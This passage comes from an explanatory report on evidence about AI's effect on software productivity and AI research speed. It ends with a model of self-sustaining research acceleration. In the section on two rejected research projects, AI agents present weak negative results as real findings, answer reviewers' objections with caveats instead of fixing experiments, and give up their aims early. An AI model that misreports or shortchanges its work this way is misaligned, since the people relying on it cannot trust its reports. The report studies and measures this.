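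METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people refuse.

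Leaving out tasks of this kind can make the measured gain much smaller than the true one. Suppose AI saves developers 4% of their time on the three quarters of their work that they submit to the study, and 50% on the quarter they keep out. The true saving is 15.5%, almost four times the measured 4%. METR therefore thinks its results probably understate the benefit, but it can't tell by how much. Some developers also ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

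In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated how much AI had increased their speed and, separately, the value of what they produced. The two can differ because AI makes it worthwhile to do minor tasks that a developer would otherwise have skipped. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the survey's self-reported productivity gain as 1.4 to 2 times.

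The 2025 trial is a reason to discount such answers. Its developers believed they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI (1/0.8), but they were working 0.84 times as fast (1/1.19). They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting the survey's answers for an error of the same size would reduce their range to between 0.9 and 1.3 times. People may judge better now that they have more experience with the tools, but nobody has shown that they do.

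### A company that doubled its pull requests

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is more favourable to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business-software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company didn't limit their spending on the tools. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

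The size of the gain depends on the measure. The main figure, pull requests written per active developer, whether merged or not, rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09, among the 564 developers with at least three active months. The measure the company used for its own target, merged pull requests per engineer, including engineers who wrote none that month, rose by a factor of 2.31.

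AI accounts for only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that, at April 2026 levels of use, AI had raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though these methods tend to understate an effect that grows over time.

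The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the gain was concentrated in newer code. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's finding of a slowdown on mature projects.

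### Who reads the extra code?

The company's number of pull requests more than tripled, partly because more people were writing them, while the number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers wrote comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

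After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, so developers lost some of the time they had saved on writing. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed roughly flat, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. That measure wouldn't reveal code that works now but is hard to change later, which was one of the main reasons maintainers in METR's review rejected patches that had passed their tests.

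Code review has also declined at AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Pull requests with signs of AI use were typically less likely to get a formal human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active people may account for it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those with no signs of AI use.

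### From code to releases to users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the extra code through to release, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows how activity changed after developers had adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved batch of changes, and a release is a version of the software published for people to use.

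| Measure | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The often-quoted 180% increase is the one in commits. Releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. If the two inputs have equal weight, a stage's output is:

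output = [½ × code^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × effort^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes the exponent on each input −3 and the outer one −1/3. If code and effort both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by only 21%. Ten times the code raises it by 26%, and more code adds almost nothing unless people also put in more effort. The equal weights are illustrative, but whenever σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much code alone can raise output.

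A count of releases may understate the gain, because each release can contain more. If pull requests grow by a factor of 2.5 and releases by a factor of 1.3, the average release contains nearly twice as many changes. But the researchers found no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores or on the download site SourceForge. The number of new apps rose in the three stores and changed little on SourceForge, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

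The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Even good apps compete for the same users' time. The app data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, so they can't show whether a business like the one He and colleagues studied got more value from its extra code.

This is better evidence against a rapid effect on the wider economy than against faster AI research. AI companies use much of their code to run their own experiments, so they can benefit from it without first finding customers. Choosing experiments and checking the results could still limit the gain.

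### Half a million lines in 11 days

A very good set of tests can remove much of this bottleneck. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. He thought the job would take a small team a year. It took 11 days, with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 doing much of the work. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

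Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. Then dozens of copies of Claude translated all 1,448 files in parallel. Two other copies reviewed each piece of code, seeing only the change and looking for reasons it might be wrong. One found a mistake that would have freed the same memory twice, in code that had compiled without errors. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked at first, so Claude fixed compiler errors and failed tests until the program ran. Sumner watched the process and changed the instructions when he saw problems.

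Bun's test suite contains about a million checks written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, calls this a crucial enabling factor. The old code also defined what the new code should do. The port therefore avoided the two difficulties that hurt agents most in SWE-CoWork, which were finding out what people want and knowing whether the work is right.

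People use the port. Later in July, Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. The port is strong evidence that agents can complete some tasks that would take people years, but it's harder to count it as a year of extra output. Sumner says Bun couldn't have spent a year on a rewrite with no benefit to users, so without AI the team would have fixed memory bugs in the old code instead. The gain is the difference between those two plans, probably worth much less than a year of a team's work.

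### What AI companies report about themselves

The share of code that AI writes depends heavily on whose code one counts. In February 2026, METR put Claude Code's share of all GitHub commits at about 4%. *Comprehension Audits* found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests to AI organisations' public repositories. The true share is probably higher, because AI use can leave no trace. At He and colleagues' company, the figure reached about 90%.

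That company's output had roughly doubled by then. If engineers had kept writing as much code as before and AI had added the other 90%, output would have risen tenfold, so AI was mostly replacing code that people would otherwise have written. An AI company's report that its models write nearly all of its code is therefore very weak evidence of how much faster its research is going.

Cunningham and colleagues collected several other measures that AI companies have published about their own work:

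- Anthropic's staff estimated on average that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than its human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.
- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

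All four figures are self-reported, and none directly measures research progress. In Demirer and colleagues' data, lines of code grew far more than releases, so the eightfold rise could accompany a much smaller gain in finished work. OpenAI's figure measures the company's inputs, and its 100-fold rise could have started from almost nothing. The comparison of research decisions comes closest to measuring the judgement forecasters care about, but an advantage on individual decisions doesn't show that the model could run a project.

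METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace is more useful because it is about how capable the resulting models are, though it depends on the company's internal index.

### Two research projects that experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for computing power, and internet access to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

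The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like the authors' own, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

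The agents repeatedly asked AI reviewers for comments, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, so a lack of feedback wasn't the main problem. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent, even though no AI review had recommended accepting their papers.

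The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two projects are also too few to estimate a success rate. Conference decisions can be inconsistent as well. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again. But bias or bad luck can't easily explain such low scores and basic faults. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, nearly all the same faults appeared.

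The results are evidence against forecasts that agents will soon take over whole research projects. They are weaker evidence against the claim that AI already speeds up research, because a human researcher could have chosen better data, stopped the bad experiments and left the engineering to the agent. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

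### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Forecasts of runaway progress need AI to speed up research so much that progress keeps accelerating even without more staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

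Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first number, the ratio of their growth rates, at 1. The third number is about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI, Epoch AI's index of general capability. The second number must then be greater than 1/6.5, so each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

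They estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. If AI gave researchers no help when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is about 9% per point ((ln 4)/16), which is below the threshold. To average 15% over those 16 points, AI would have to make researchers about 12 times as productive. If the true gain is only twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey, the figure is about 4%.

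The conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends on rough inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort still triples, the first number rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below their 9% estimate. The average could also hide a recent increase. If productivity had gone from twice to four times its old level over the last four ECI points, the latest return would be about 17% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

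A loop that falls short of the threshold can still make progress much faster. In the model, if the three numbers multiply to p and p stays constant below 1, capabilities eventually grow 1/(1 − p) times as fast as they would without the loop. A return of 9% per point makes p a little under 0.6, so the pace of progress would more than double and then level off. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up for Anthropic would correspond to a p of about 0.47 if AI caused the whole speed-up and the pace had stopped rising. A loop about half as strong as the threshold would therefore produce a single doubling. A pace that kept rising while staff and computing power grew no faster than before would be much better evidence of runaway progress than a single doubling.

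Even then, the acceleration might not reach the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making a training program run faster, from the broad ones that matter in most jobs. AI could keep improving at narrow capabilities while broad ones improved slowly for lack of suitable data. Algorithms that learn from far fewer examples could extend the gains to other work, but agents would first have to discover them, which takes the kind of open-ended research that agents failed at in Kirgis and colleagues' test.
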